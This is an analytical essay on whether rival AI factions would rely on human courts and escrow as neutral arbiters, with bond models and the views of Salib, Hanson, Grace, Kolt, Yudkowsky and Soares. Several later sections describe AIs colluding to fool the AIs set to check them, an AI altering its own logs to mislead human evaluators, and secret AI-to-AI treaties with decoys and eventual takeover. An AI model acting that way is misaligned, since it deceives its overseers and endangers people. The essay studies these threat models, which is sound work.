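# Human courts and escrow as neutral arbiters between rival AI systems

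## Why rivals who distrust each other may need an outside party

Rival AI factions are hypothetical AI systems, or groups of them, with conflicting goals and roughly comparable power, none under full human control. One proposal for how they could make deals with one another gives a role to human courts and escrow agents. People would hold the parties' deposits, record their agreements and decide their disputes. A court in this role would be a neutral arbiter, an outside party that decides between two others and has no stake in which of them wins.

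Others doubt that capable AIs would need people for this, and expect the AIs to bind themselves to each other by technical means. A middle view is that humans would judge and machines would enforce. The disagreement starts from the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because both know that one side would gain by breaking it later.

### An exchange that fails

Suppose system A runs a datacentre and system B is good at designing chips. A would supply B with computing time, and B would use it to design a chip for A. Each delivery uses up 6 units of some resource that both value, supplied by the side that makes it, and is worth 10 units to the side that receives it. If both deliver, each gains 10 − 6 = 4 units. A has to deliver first, because B needs the computing time to design the chip.

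Once A has delivered, B has 10 units of value. Finishing the job would take 6 of these and leave B with 4, so B is 6 better off if it defaults, and A loses 6. A can predict this, so it keeps its computing time and both sides get nothing. Together they forgo 8 units, although neither has misunderstood anything. Payment on delivery would not help, because A would then be the one tempted to default.

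The law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model contracts as a way of changing what a defaulter gains. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib explained to Daniel Filan that human merchants face the same problem as A and B. Merchants often manage without a court because they expect to meet again, and this can work for A and B too. If each round is followed by another with probability p, and A never deals again with a partner that has cheated, an honest B expects 4/(1 − p) in total, while a cheating B gets 10 once. B does better by being honest when p is above 0.6.

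Rivals may not be able to count on that, because a deal large enough to shift the balance of power between them might leave no next round worth protecting. Salib, in the same interview, grants that reputation matters a great deal in ordinary commerce, but observes that systems running on reputation alone tend to be tight communities making small, repeated trades. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that AI agents may by default attract little trust from people or from other agents, because they can deceive and hide what they do, and because whoever deploys them can easily create or destroy them. Unless the machines can bind themselves, for instance through programs that each side reads before acting, an outside party has to change B's payoffs.

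### What a bond changes

Before A delivers, let B hand an arbiter a bond, a deposit of size K that B forfeits if the arbiter finds that it broke the deal. The arbiter makes mistakes. A real defaulter loses the bond with probability q, and an honest party wrongly loses it with probability e. An honest B then expects 4 − eK, and a defaulting B expects 10 − qK. Honesty is the better choice when

(q − e) × K > 6.

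The left side is the extra loss that a defaulter expects compared with an honest party, and the right side is what B saves by not doing the work. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the bond must exceed 7.5. If the arbiter never erred, a bond of 6 would exactly equal what B saves, but this arbiter lets off one defaulter in ten and punishes one honest party in ten.

B must also want the deal. Honest trade is worth 4 to B, so the arbiter's fee plus the expected cost of a wrongful penalty, eK, must stay below 4. With a bond of 7.5, the arbiter's mistakes cost an honest B 0.75 on average. That leaves at most 3.25 for the fee, including the cost of having the deposit tied up. A larger bond is a stronger deterrent, but it makes this condition harder to meet because each wrongful penalty costs more. The table shows this trade-off for arbiters of different quality.

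| Chance of penalising a defaulter (q) | Chance of penalising an honest party (e) | Bond must exceed | Cost of mistakes to an honest party at that bond | Room left for the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.12 | 0.06 | 3.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

An arbiter who is right 70% of the time is too unreliable for this trade, even if the service is free. One who misses half of all defaults but never punishes an honest party would work quite well with a bond above 12. A larger bond makes up for missed defaults, but it makes wrongful penalties worse.

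B decides based on its own estimates of these probabilities. If B suspects that the arbiter favors A, and puts its own risk of a wrongful penalty at 0.4 while q stays at 0.9, the bond must again exceed 12. B's expected cost from mistakes is then 4.8, so it refuses. Rivals therefore need an arbiter they both believe is neutral, which is a stronger requirement than the arbiter being fair.

Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, proved a similar limit for a related design. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out funds, takes the buyer's payment into escrow. A buyer who receives nothing can wager that an arbiter will side with it. The seller then either gives up or stakes the same amount, and whoever loses the arbitration gets nothing back. A wager can make honesty the best course for both sides only if the arbiter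 errs less than half the time. At an error rate of 0.1, the wager can be anywhere from a ninth of the price to nine times the price, while at 0.4 the range narrows to between two-thirds and one and a half times the price. If the wager is too small, a cheating seller would contest a true complaint, and if it is too large, an honest seller would give in to a false one. The bond condition has the same basis, since no bond works unless q is greater than e.

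Schwartzbach's design has an advantage over the simple bond because the arbiter acts only when someone complains and backs the complaint with money. Two honest parties therefore never reach arbitration, so its errors can't harm them. In the exchange between A and B, such a rule would lower e even if the arbiter's judgment were no better.

### Who holds the money, and who gets it

When a court orders payment after a default, someone has to find and seize the defaulter's assets, which could be hopeless against a powerful AI system. An arbiter who already holds the defaulter's bond can collect it without force by refusing to return it.

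A rival may also fail to collect after a default because the defaulter has nothing left. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Owners can therefore spread their activity over many thinly funded entities, which makes a capital requirement on each one ineffective. Zucca's concern is who pays when an AI entity causes harm, but the same tactic would presumably frustrate a rival trying to collect on a broken deal. It does not affect a deposit that an outside party already holds.

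However, the arbiter now moves last and could keep the bond. In the example, it holds at least 7.5 and earns at most 3.25 for returning it, so on a single deal theft pays better than honest service. Schwartzbach notes that operators of darknet markets, which are anonymous online markets that often sell illegal goods, have repeatedly disappeared with buyers' escrowed funds, and that hackers have emptied other such markets. Established intermediaries mostly behave better because their future business is worth more than any one deposit and because courts protect depositors. An arbiter between AI factions would need some equivalent safeguard, and the sums might be far too large for any reputation to secure.

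Paying a forfeited bond to A tempts it to accuse an honest B, even though the payment looks fair when A has lost 6. If a false claim succeeds one time in ten and wins a bond of 7.5, it is worth 0.75 on average, so A should complain after every deal if complaining is free. With these numbers, requiring A to stake more than about 0.83 on its claim removes the temptation. Schwartzbach finds the same effect when the winner of an arbitration also collects the loser's wager. To keep honesty as attractive as before, both sides must wager 12.5% more at an error rate of 0.1 and three times as much at 0.4.

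Another remedy is to destroy the money. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes an escrow for digital goods, designed by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, in which buyer and seller both post deposits. In some disputes, the contract destroys both deposits and the buyer's payment. Nobody profits from a false complaint under that rule, but a real victim loses its own deposit and gets no compensation. Letting the arbiter keep forfeited bonds would be worse, because the arbiter would then gain by finding defaults. Schwartzbach's basic version avoids this by paying the arbiter out of the loser's wager, whichever side loses.

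### Five services in one arbiter

The arbiter in the example did several jobs at once. They come apart, and different people or machines could do them.

One job for an outside party is to keep the authoritative copy of what A and B promised, so that neither can later produce a different version. Commercial tools for this already exist. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records what an AI agent agreed to before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves. A log like that can show what the parties promised, but not whether they did it.

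Finding facts means establishing whether the design arrived and whether a chip built from it runs. The values of q and e depend heavily on how well somebody can do this. Interpreting the agreement's terms is a separate task and can be harder. If the agreement asks only for a "working" design and the chip runs at 90% of the speed A had in mind, both systems may accept every measurement and still disagree about whether B defaulted.

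An escrow agent holds assets for the parties and releases them when agreed conditions are met. Sometimes the promised thing itself can go into escrow, as a payment can, but a party that promises to do work next month or to refrain from an attack has to post a bond instead. The last service is imposing sanctions. This is easy when the sanction is forfeiting a bond already in hand. Collecting damages larger than the deposit, or banning the defaulter from future dealings, requires either force or the cooperation of everyone else who might deal with the defaulter.

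In Schwartzbach's contract, software holds the money and pays it out, but no program can establish that a physical item reached the buyer, so the contract relies on an arbiter to determine that. AIs might be able to do without humans for custody but not for interpretation, or the reverse, so any argument that they don't need humans has to be made separately for each service.

### Standing is a different thing

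Standing is the legal capacity to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name. According to Gervais and Nay (2023), *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, only "persons" can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and these include both human beings and legal creations such as corporations. Standing and neutral arbitration, which an outside party provides, can each exist without the other. For example, two AI systems with no legal status could send digital coins to an escrow agent who follows the ruling of an agreed panel. An AI with full standing would still have no neutral arbiter if its rival controlled the only court it could sue in.

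Legal standing still affects how well the service works. Without it, the coins that B deposits legally belong to B's owner, who might demand them back from the escrow agent. Salib similarly tells Filan that if a developer emptied its model's digital wallet, the law would by default treat the coins as the developer's own. The escrow agent's promise also has no legal force for B if B cannot be a party to a contract. If the factions were outside human control and nobody could enforce an owner's title against them, they would lose little by lacking standing, and the bond would still work for as long as the arbiter could keep hold of it.

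AI agents in late 2026 transact through human or corporate principals and cannot sue in their own name. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that they lack personhood and standing, and mentions enlisting humans to act for them as a possible workaround. US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", though the case concerned only computer-access statutes. Delaware may go furthest the other way. A draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a company with an AI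 agent as its manager and a human or a Delaware business entity as its sole member. At the agent's direction, the company could sue and be sued in its own name, according to the proposal's sponsors in Fortune (2026). Standing would belong to the company rather than the agent, and applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down, so the bill would not cover an AI outside human control. The bill is not yet law. On 30 November, Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reported that it was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

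## The case that rival AIs would keep using human courts

The first arguments for keeping AI systems under ordinary law were mainly about how people could stay safe among machines more capable than themselves. Rivalry between AIs matters to these arguments because AIs that rely on the law to protect them from each other have a reason not to break it to rob people.

### The same law for machines and people

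The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a series of blog posts. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster from any powerful AI with the wrong values. Hanson argues that people already live at peace with foreigners whose values they don't share, thanks to trade, contracts, law and treaties. For these methods to work, strangers only need to know what behavior to expect from each other, speak languages that someone can translate, and be able to make commitments and monitor the acts that matter most.

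Hanson therefore advises humans and robots to keep the peace within each group through the same or similar institutions as they use between the groups, with as few formal distinctions as possible. A dispute between two AIs would then fall under the same law as a dispute between an AI and a human supplier. He has also compared people in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have little left to sell, so they care much more about whether the locals respect property than about what the locals value.

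In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why societies don't rob their retirees, who could hardly prevent it. Organizing the robbery takes a lot of effort, so it is worthwhile only if the victims own enough. Once a majority has robbed one group, it can rob another more easily, so each of its members has reason to fear being next. A group with many ties to the rest of society is harder to rob, because its members hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest a different victim.

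The post quotes a 1994 essay by Hanson about uploads, which are human minds copied into software. He advised letting uploads lend and sell to each other through the same institutions they use with ordinary people. This is close to AIs using human courts for their dealings with each other. But Hanson adds the conditions that the robots stay integrated into society and gain power gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step.

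One reader objected that majorities have often exterminated minorities. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition that suggests a limit to Hanson's argument. The Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, since nobody could recover a loan from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons. The plunder spread and hurt the whole country, as Hanson would expect, but it continued because the Inquisition was largely autonomous and the king could do little to stop it. Hanson's argument shows that plunder harms a society, but not that it won't happen.

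### Why a majority would keep the law

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, at first doubted that law could restrain machines much more powerful than people. She partly changed her mind after noticing that people with this worry usually picture one strong AI facing one weak human, then generalize to a world with many of each.

In her account, when there is no law and no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants and everyone suffers from continual fighting. She defines law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict, so a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces a group stronger than itself.

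Anyone who wants to break this arrangement has to win over a majority at the same time, before the rest find out. Those they approach risk punishment even for keeping quiet, so they have good reason to report the plot. The plot also becomes easier to notice as it grows.

The number of powerful agents matters a lot here. Suppose people hold 10% of the power, AI factions split the other 90% equally, and each faction that a plotter approaches has an independent 20% chance of reporting it.

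| Number of AI factions | Others a plotter must recruit for a majority | Chance that none of them reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 30 | 16 | 3% |
| 100 | 55 | about 1 in 200,000 |

Grace concludes that a world with a few dominant AIs is dangerous, but that one with many AIs of similar power may be fairly stable, even if people are weak. This assumes that the AIs act independently, which is optimistic. Copies of one model might all respond to a proposal in the same way, in which case a hundred copies would count as one faction.

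Her second reason is that a successful plunder sets a precedent. Suppose six of the ten factions in the table, which have 9 units each, seize everything that the other four and the people own. If the fighting destroys a fifth of all resources, 80 units remain and each winner has 13.3. Each winner gains if the plunder ends there. But four of the six could then rob the other two, three of those four could rob the fourth, and two of those three could rob the third. With a fifth of all resources lost each time, the final pair share 41 units. Each of the original six had a one in three chance of ending up in that pair, so it could expect 6.8 units, less than the 9 it began with.

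Neither reason depends on kindness or any other specifically human trait, so Grace thinks they might carry over to machines. She is less sure how much of today's stability comes from empathy and conformity. To test this, she considers how societies treat people whom the majority would gladly rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks these people fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

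### Where the law might stop

The precedent deters plunder only if the plunderers expect more plunder to follow. Suppose all ten factions rob the people and nobody else, and each is confident the plunder will end there. Each faction gains up to one unit, minus what it loses in the fight, and doesn't have to worry about a next round.

Grace warns against any obvious point at which the law could stop applying, and a clean line between humans and AIs would be the most obvious one. Such a line would also make a plot easier to start, because everyone could guess who would be on which side without asking. She would rather see a wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship across the boundary. She thinks the worst design would give humans and AIs separate laws, or entirely separate systems, as foreign nations have.

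This argument has awkward implications for policy, because state statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI draw a line between AIs and humans, whatever their other merits. A special tribunal for disputes between AIs would also draw one, even if its judges were human, but an ordinary court that hears every kind of case would not. Opponents reply that AIs could draw the line themselves by respecting each other's property but not humans'.

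### Trade that a court can protect

Salib and Goldstein also give a formal model of what a court does for the parties to a bargain. In it, a buyer and a seller each choose whether to perform their side, and the payoffs depend on whether anyone can enforce the bargain.

| | Neither performs | One performs and the other cheats | Both perform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforceable contract | 1 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the victim | 3 each |
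| Enforceable contract | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With a contract, the court makes a party that cheats pay roughly what the bargain was worth, and litigation costs leave both sides with a payoff of 2. Each side then always does better by performing, so rational parties perform and the court rarely has to act.

The authors apply this to a much larger conflict. In their model, humans and AIs can attack each other or leave each other alone. If neither attacks, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack.

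A contract not to attack would not help, however fair the courts. As Salib told Filan, the victim has no court to go to if all the judges are dead. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each bargain has a payoff of 3 for each side, and the two sides can keep trading, whereas they can fight the war only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

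This case depends on how much future trade the parties expect. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If every round has one chance in a thousand of being the last, the expected total is 3,000, and adding rounds can't raise it. For the total to pass 5,000, the chance of ending must stay below 6 in 10,000 per round. Splitting the same trade into smaller deals wouldn't help, because each deal would be worth less. They also note that peace is stable in the model only if the number of rounds has no fixed end.

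Even with enough trade ahead, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because neither side wants to be the only one at peace. Let V be the value of continued trade to each side, and let b be the probability that a side assigns to the other staying peaceful. Trading is then worth bV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000b + 1,000(1 − b). Trading is better when

b > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

When trade is worth barely more than war, a small doubt is enough to start a war. At V = 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure the other will keep the peace. The threshold falls to 50% at V = 6,000 and 10% at V = 14,000.

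Salib and Goldstein think law could reduce this doubt even if it changed no one's payoffs. Granting AIs enforceable rights would signal that people intend to trade and understand the benefits. The law would act as a focal point, an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the other to choose it.

They also point to evidence that trade is associated with peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but voting for peace is very different from choosing not to attack when an attack would be advantageous.

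### From human-AI trade to trade between AIs

The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that there could be many AI systems, but suggest that the first to reach human-level ability might crowd out investment in others, so treating AIs as one actor may be accurate. If they are right, there will be no rival AIs with disputes for courts to judge.

If there are rival AIs, though, part of Salib and Goldstein's argument fits disputes between them better than disputes between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein describe the legal system as a "neutral third party" when they explain bargains between people. An AI in a dispute with a human would have good reason to question that description, since the judge is also human. Two AIs in a dispute with each other could both regard a human judge as an outsider.

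Unlike trade between humans and AIs, trade between rival AIs also doesn't require people to remain useful as workers. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips could go on hiring people for a long time, because people don't need chips to live, but that an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve. In either case, two AI factions can gain from exchanging chip designs for computing time, and they would need people only as arbiters.

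Kolt expects AI agents to take three roles in the legal system. They become subjects of law when their actions comply with or violate it, whether or not anyone can hold them liable. They become consumers of law when they use contracts and courts to achieve their goals. They become producers and enforcers of law when they draft statutes, interpret contracts or write judicial opinions, as some already do experimentally.

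The role of consumer matters most here because it requires no loyalty to human institutions. Kolt imagines a start-up staffed by agents. One buys market data and sues when the seller fails to deliver, and another licenses a patent and goes to court over a leaked secret. They use the courts because litigation helps them do their jobs. He writes that agents will deal in this way with other actors, "human or non-human", but the counterparties in his examples are data providers, patent holders and investors.

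*Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence could be a party to a contract in its own right, "either with humans or with other AGIs". English and American courts already decide whether a contract exists from what the parties said and did, without inquiring into their private intentions, so a judge could rule on what two AIs agreed without first settling whether they have minds. Linarelli adds that designers would have to make such systems compatible with human practices of exchange. That seems harder when both parties are machines and may have developed their own practices.

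### The neutrality argument

Hanson and Grace argue for a law that covers everyone, and a law of that kind could have machine judges. Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce contracts between humans and AIs, and Kolt describes agents that sue firms. None of these positions is the same as the claim that rival AIs would choose human arbiters because they are neutral. That narrower claim can, however, be assembled from their parts and from the commitment problem:

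1. Two or more AI factions have comparable power, so none can cheaply take what it wants from the others.
2. The factions could gain by trading, but some trades require one side to perform first.
3. They do not yet have a machine device for binding themselves that both sides trust.
4. Human arbiters are too weak to seize the stakes and keep them.
5. Neither faction built the human courts, so neither has to fear that its rival designed them to favor itself.

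If all five hold, each faction does better by taking its disputes to a human arbiter than by giving up the trade or accepting a judge that its rival made.

The first two premises set up the problem, and the models above show how it arises. The third premise would stop being true as soon as both sides trusted some technical substitute.

The fourth premise treats human weakness as an advantage. In the earlier example of systems A and B, the arbiter stood to gain more by keeping the bond than by returning it. A strong arbiter might get away with keeping it. People who stole from one of two powerful factions would face retaliation from it, and the other faction would have reason to worry about its own deposits. Returning the bond is the arbiter's better choice if the expected punishment outweighs the extra gain from keeping it. This works less well if the stakes are things that people could use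 to defend themselves, such as weapons. Weakness also makes it easier for the loser of a case to ignore the ruling.

The fifth premise is meant to remove suspicion. B refused to trade when it thought the arbiter favored A, and it would have good reason to think the same of a judge that A had built. Human courts are older than either system, and both systems can study the courts' published decisions to predict how they will rule. Kolt's third role threatens that trust. If judges come to rely on an AI model to read evidence and draft opinions, and one faction shares that model's origins, the other will reasonably doubt that it is dealing with a human court.

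Grace's mechanism suggests another use for a shared arbiter when there are many factions. Factions that promise to side with whoever is being dominated need a way to tell who that is, and in most fights both sides will claim to be the victim. A ruling from a court that every faction recognizes would let the others act together without first agreeing on the facts. The court would need very little force of its own, provided the other factions were willing to act.

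The premises require an arbiter that is weak, familiar to both sides and independent of both, but not necessarily human. An old, well-studied program with no resources of its own might qualify if both sides could be sure nobody had tampered with it. For now, human courts have the advantage that they already exist.

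## The case that AIs would settle matters among themselves

If rival AIs need an arbiter that is weak, familiar and independent, they might build one themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect capable AIs to do something like this. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement, replies to people who hope that AIs would need the law.

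People who expect AIs to settle matters among themselves argue that there may be only one powerful AI. If there are more, the AIs may merge or find ways to verify each other's honesty. If they keep separate property instead, then on this view they have no reason to let people own any of it, and a legal order that began with people owning nearly everything would not last.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether property law among AIs would keep people safe. This is a different question from whether AIs would use people as judges, because a judge doesn't have to own much or be worth trading with. Some of their claims therefore count much more against humans keeping property than against humans serving as arbiters.

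### There may be no rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, first, that several AIs of comparable ability will exist. One AI could make a breakthrough, dominate its competitors and control the world. They count any amount of machinery as a single AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows, so a million copies working toward the same end are one AI. They consider the question hard to call, and claim only that a plan requiring several AIs starts at a disadvantage.

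If one AI does win, it has no equals to have disputes with, and human arbitration ends along with human ownership. The race looks close at present. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario written with the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, begins by observing that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. But a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. In the group's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, AI eventually makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster. A company one month behind would then be behind by about four years of progress at the ordinary pace.

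### How AIs could do without an arbiter

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if several comparable AIs existed, they would probably have ways to cooperate that people lack. An AI might be able to inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal, rather than having to guess. If minds proved too hard to read, the AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to verify. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they argue that guaranteeing nobody will break a deal would make many new deals possible.

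This claim directly challenges the case for human courts as neutral arbiters, which assumes that rival AIs have no machine they both trust. A jointly built AI could keep the records, hold the deposits, interpret the agreement and impose the penalties. It would also be far faster than a court. AI 2027 describes a model, Agent-4, whose copies each think at about 50 times human speed, so a three-month hearing would feel to one of them like more than twelve years. Rivals would accept such delays only if disputes were rare or they had no better option.

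In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIs could secretly cooperate against people who try to play them off against each other (item 35). In his example, one AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. People have a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, check the designs. The designer can't work out what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by cheating the people who set them against each other. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. A superhuman checker can see, though people can't, that the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

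A reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* makes a similar point about the leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial powers against each other. The scheme fails because the powers understand each other better than the leader understands either of them. An arbiter is in a different position because it isn't trying to outwit anyone and doesn't need to keep the parties apart. But Item 35 still counts against arbiters, because two AIs that can guarantee a conspiracy can presumably guarantee an ordinary trade in the same way, so they wouldn't need a court.

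### What people cannot check

In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In the supplement, he and Soares similarly argue that if an AI offered to build a jointly trusted successor with humanity, people could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell whether the offer would cheat them.

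This is a strong reason to think people would do badly as parties to such deals, but an arbiter has an easier task. To decide whether system B delivered a working chip, a judge has to examine the chip and the agreement, but doesn't need to verify what either system wants. The parties need to predict how the judge will rule, but AIs would presumably understand people much better than people understand AIs.

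An AI may fool human judges who can't detect its cheating. In the 2026 scenario, the US government orders two AIs, Agent-4 and Elara-3, to each test whether the other has the goals its developers intended, and human experts weigh the results. Agent-4 is hostile, and Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure of it. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's behavior, and the experts find the evidence ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, as "more likely than not to be misaligned".

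The verdict is correct, but a court ruling on evidence like this would often be wrong. Rival AIs might accept human judgment on whether a shipment arrived, but not on whether the other side is secretly planning an attack.

### Hens, eggs and the henhouse

Hanson and Grace argued that AIs would hesitate to rob people for fear of being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that two AIs can promise to leave each other's things alone without declaring that most of the Earth belongs to people. If one AI took people's property, the other would not consider it a thief, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn.

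Yudkowsky and Soares add that people never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently didn't respect the property of people from other cultures. European states, for example, divided much of Africa among themselves by treaty and ignored the claims of the Africans who lived there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to greatly prefer a similar arrangement, made among themselves without regard to human claims, to a "joint hallucination" in which slow and stupid primates control almost everything.

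This is a serious problem for human ownership. Both AIs have to agree on whose property to respect, and the obvious place to draw the line is between AIs and humans, as Grace feared. The argument is much weaker against human arbitration. Two farmers who disagreed about some eggs would not ask the hen to decide, but only because she can't understand the question, not because she owns nothing. People can read a contract, and they could arbitrate between AIs more capable than themselves, just as referees are usually worse players than those they referee.

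The deposits in an escrow account belong to the AIs, so a faction that raided the account would be robbing its rival. Similarly, a farmer who is entitled to the eggs in his henhouse would still be stealing if he took grain that a neighbor had stored there.

Human courts might protect some human property, but not reliably. Suppose two AIs each hold 45% of all resources and people hold the other 10%. The AIs could seize everything people own and gain up to 5 percentage points each. If the seizure also destroyed the courts, and the trade that depends on them were worth more than that to each AI, neither would want to go ahead. But the AIs would do better still by taking the property and sparing the judges, so human arbitration could survive while most people lost everything.

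### The city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey. Mice own most of the property, and people must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power, although nobody could predict when the revolution would come or what government would follow. They expect people to lose power in the same way if they legally own and control what far more capable AIs could take.

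Every human in that city would gain from ignoring the mice. Arbitration is different because a ruling between two AIs gives the AI it favors a reason to uphold it. People settle disputes by tossing a coin for much the same reason. A mouse on a board would work about as well, but nobody keeps mice for this purpose because coins are cheaper. If the comparison holds, AIs would use human judges only until something else did the job better.

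Weak groups sometimes keep a place in a stronger society. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), partly a response to items 34 and 35, describes how cats get people to feed them and often to provide medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and the cats have no influence over that. The Amish do better, because they can negotiate lower medical fees by credibly promising not to sue. The promise is credible because anyone who starts a lawsuit will reliably have to leave the community.

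The Amish case is closer to arbitration, because a weak group benefits from making credible promises. It is also a warning, because according to the essay, the Amish could not sustain their culture in Europe.

### The treaty in AI 2027

AI 2027, a forecast in story form, describes in detail how AIs might reach a settlement of their own. It helps show what such a settlement would require, but it isn't evidence that one would happen. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal.

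In the ending where the American company slows down to make its AI safer, the resulting system, Safer-4, is loyal to its developers. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is not, and offers to sell out China. The two AIs divide up the property rights to space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is stronger. Neither trusts the other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce the deal, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. A public peace treaty serves as a decoy and gives both countries a reason to replace their old chips. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the decoy.

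In the other ending, the race continues and both AIs are disloyal. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between them, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The 2026 scenario ends with a similar deal among three AIs. Deep-2, a Chinese system, gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The author calls Consensus-1 an "impartial arbiter" and compares it to a government. The author first tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one where it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the world. Since the idea came from AI 2027, the 2026 scenario adds little independent support.

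The most dangerous stage is the changeover to the new AI. As AI 2027 explains, a side that reneges when 30% of its systems are already running the new AI has to fight that 30% as well as everything its rival has. This protects two equal sides quite well, but in the story the American company at one point has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. The table shows what a defector would have against everyone else, using computing power as a rough measure of strength and giving the Chinese side 100 units.

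| Share of the defector's chips already replaced | Two equal sides | Defector starts five times stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 450 against 150 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 |

Until the stronger side had replaced 40% of its chips, it could break the deal and still outmatch everyone else. The two sides in AI 2027 replace their chips in parallel, which would leave the weaker side exposed for that whole period. The stronger side could replace its chips first instead, but its rival would have to be sure that the replacements were real.

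In both endings of AI 2027, international monitoring provides this assurance. People do even more in the 2026 scenario, where making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, with inspectors from several nations on site. The inspectors check compliance but don't decide disputes, and the public hears nothing about the deal over space. Still, the AIs in this story need human inspectors when cheating would be most tempting.

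A human court could not have replaced Consensus-1 in these stories, because the deals depended on secrecy. DeepCent-2 could not have asked a judge to enforce its promise to betray China without revealing the plan. AIs can use a human court only for bargains they are willing to show people, which might include trades of chip designs and computing time but not plans against humanity.

### Before machines can replace the arbiter

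Several of these claims assume abilities that AI systems don't yet have. Item 35 of *AGI Ruin* applies only once AIs can reason about each other's code, and Yudkowsky notes that the commitment in his first example is beyond human-level intelligences. AI 2027 describes jointly designing a treaty-enforcing AI as "impossible today", but easy once somebody has worked out how to give a superintelligence the goals its designers intend.

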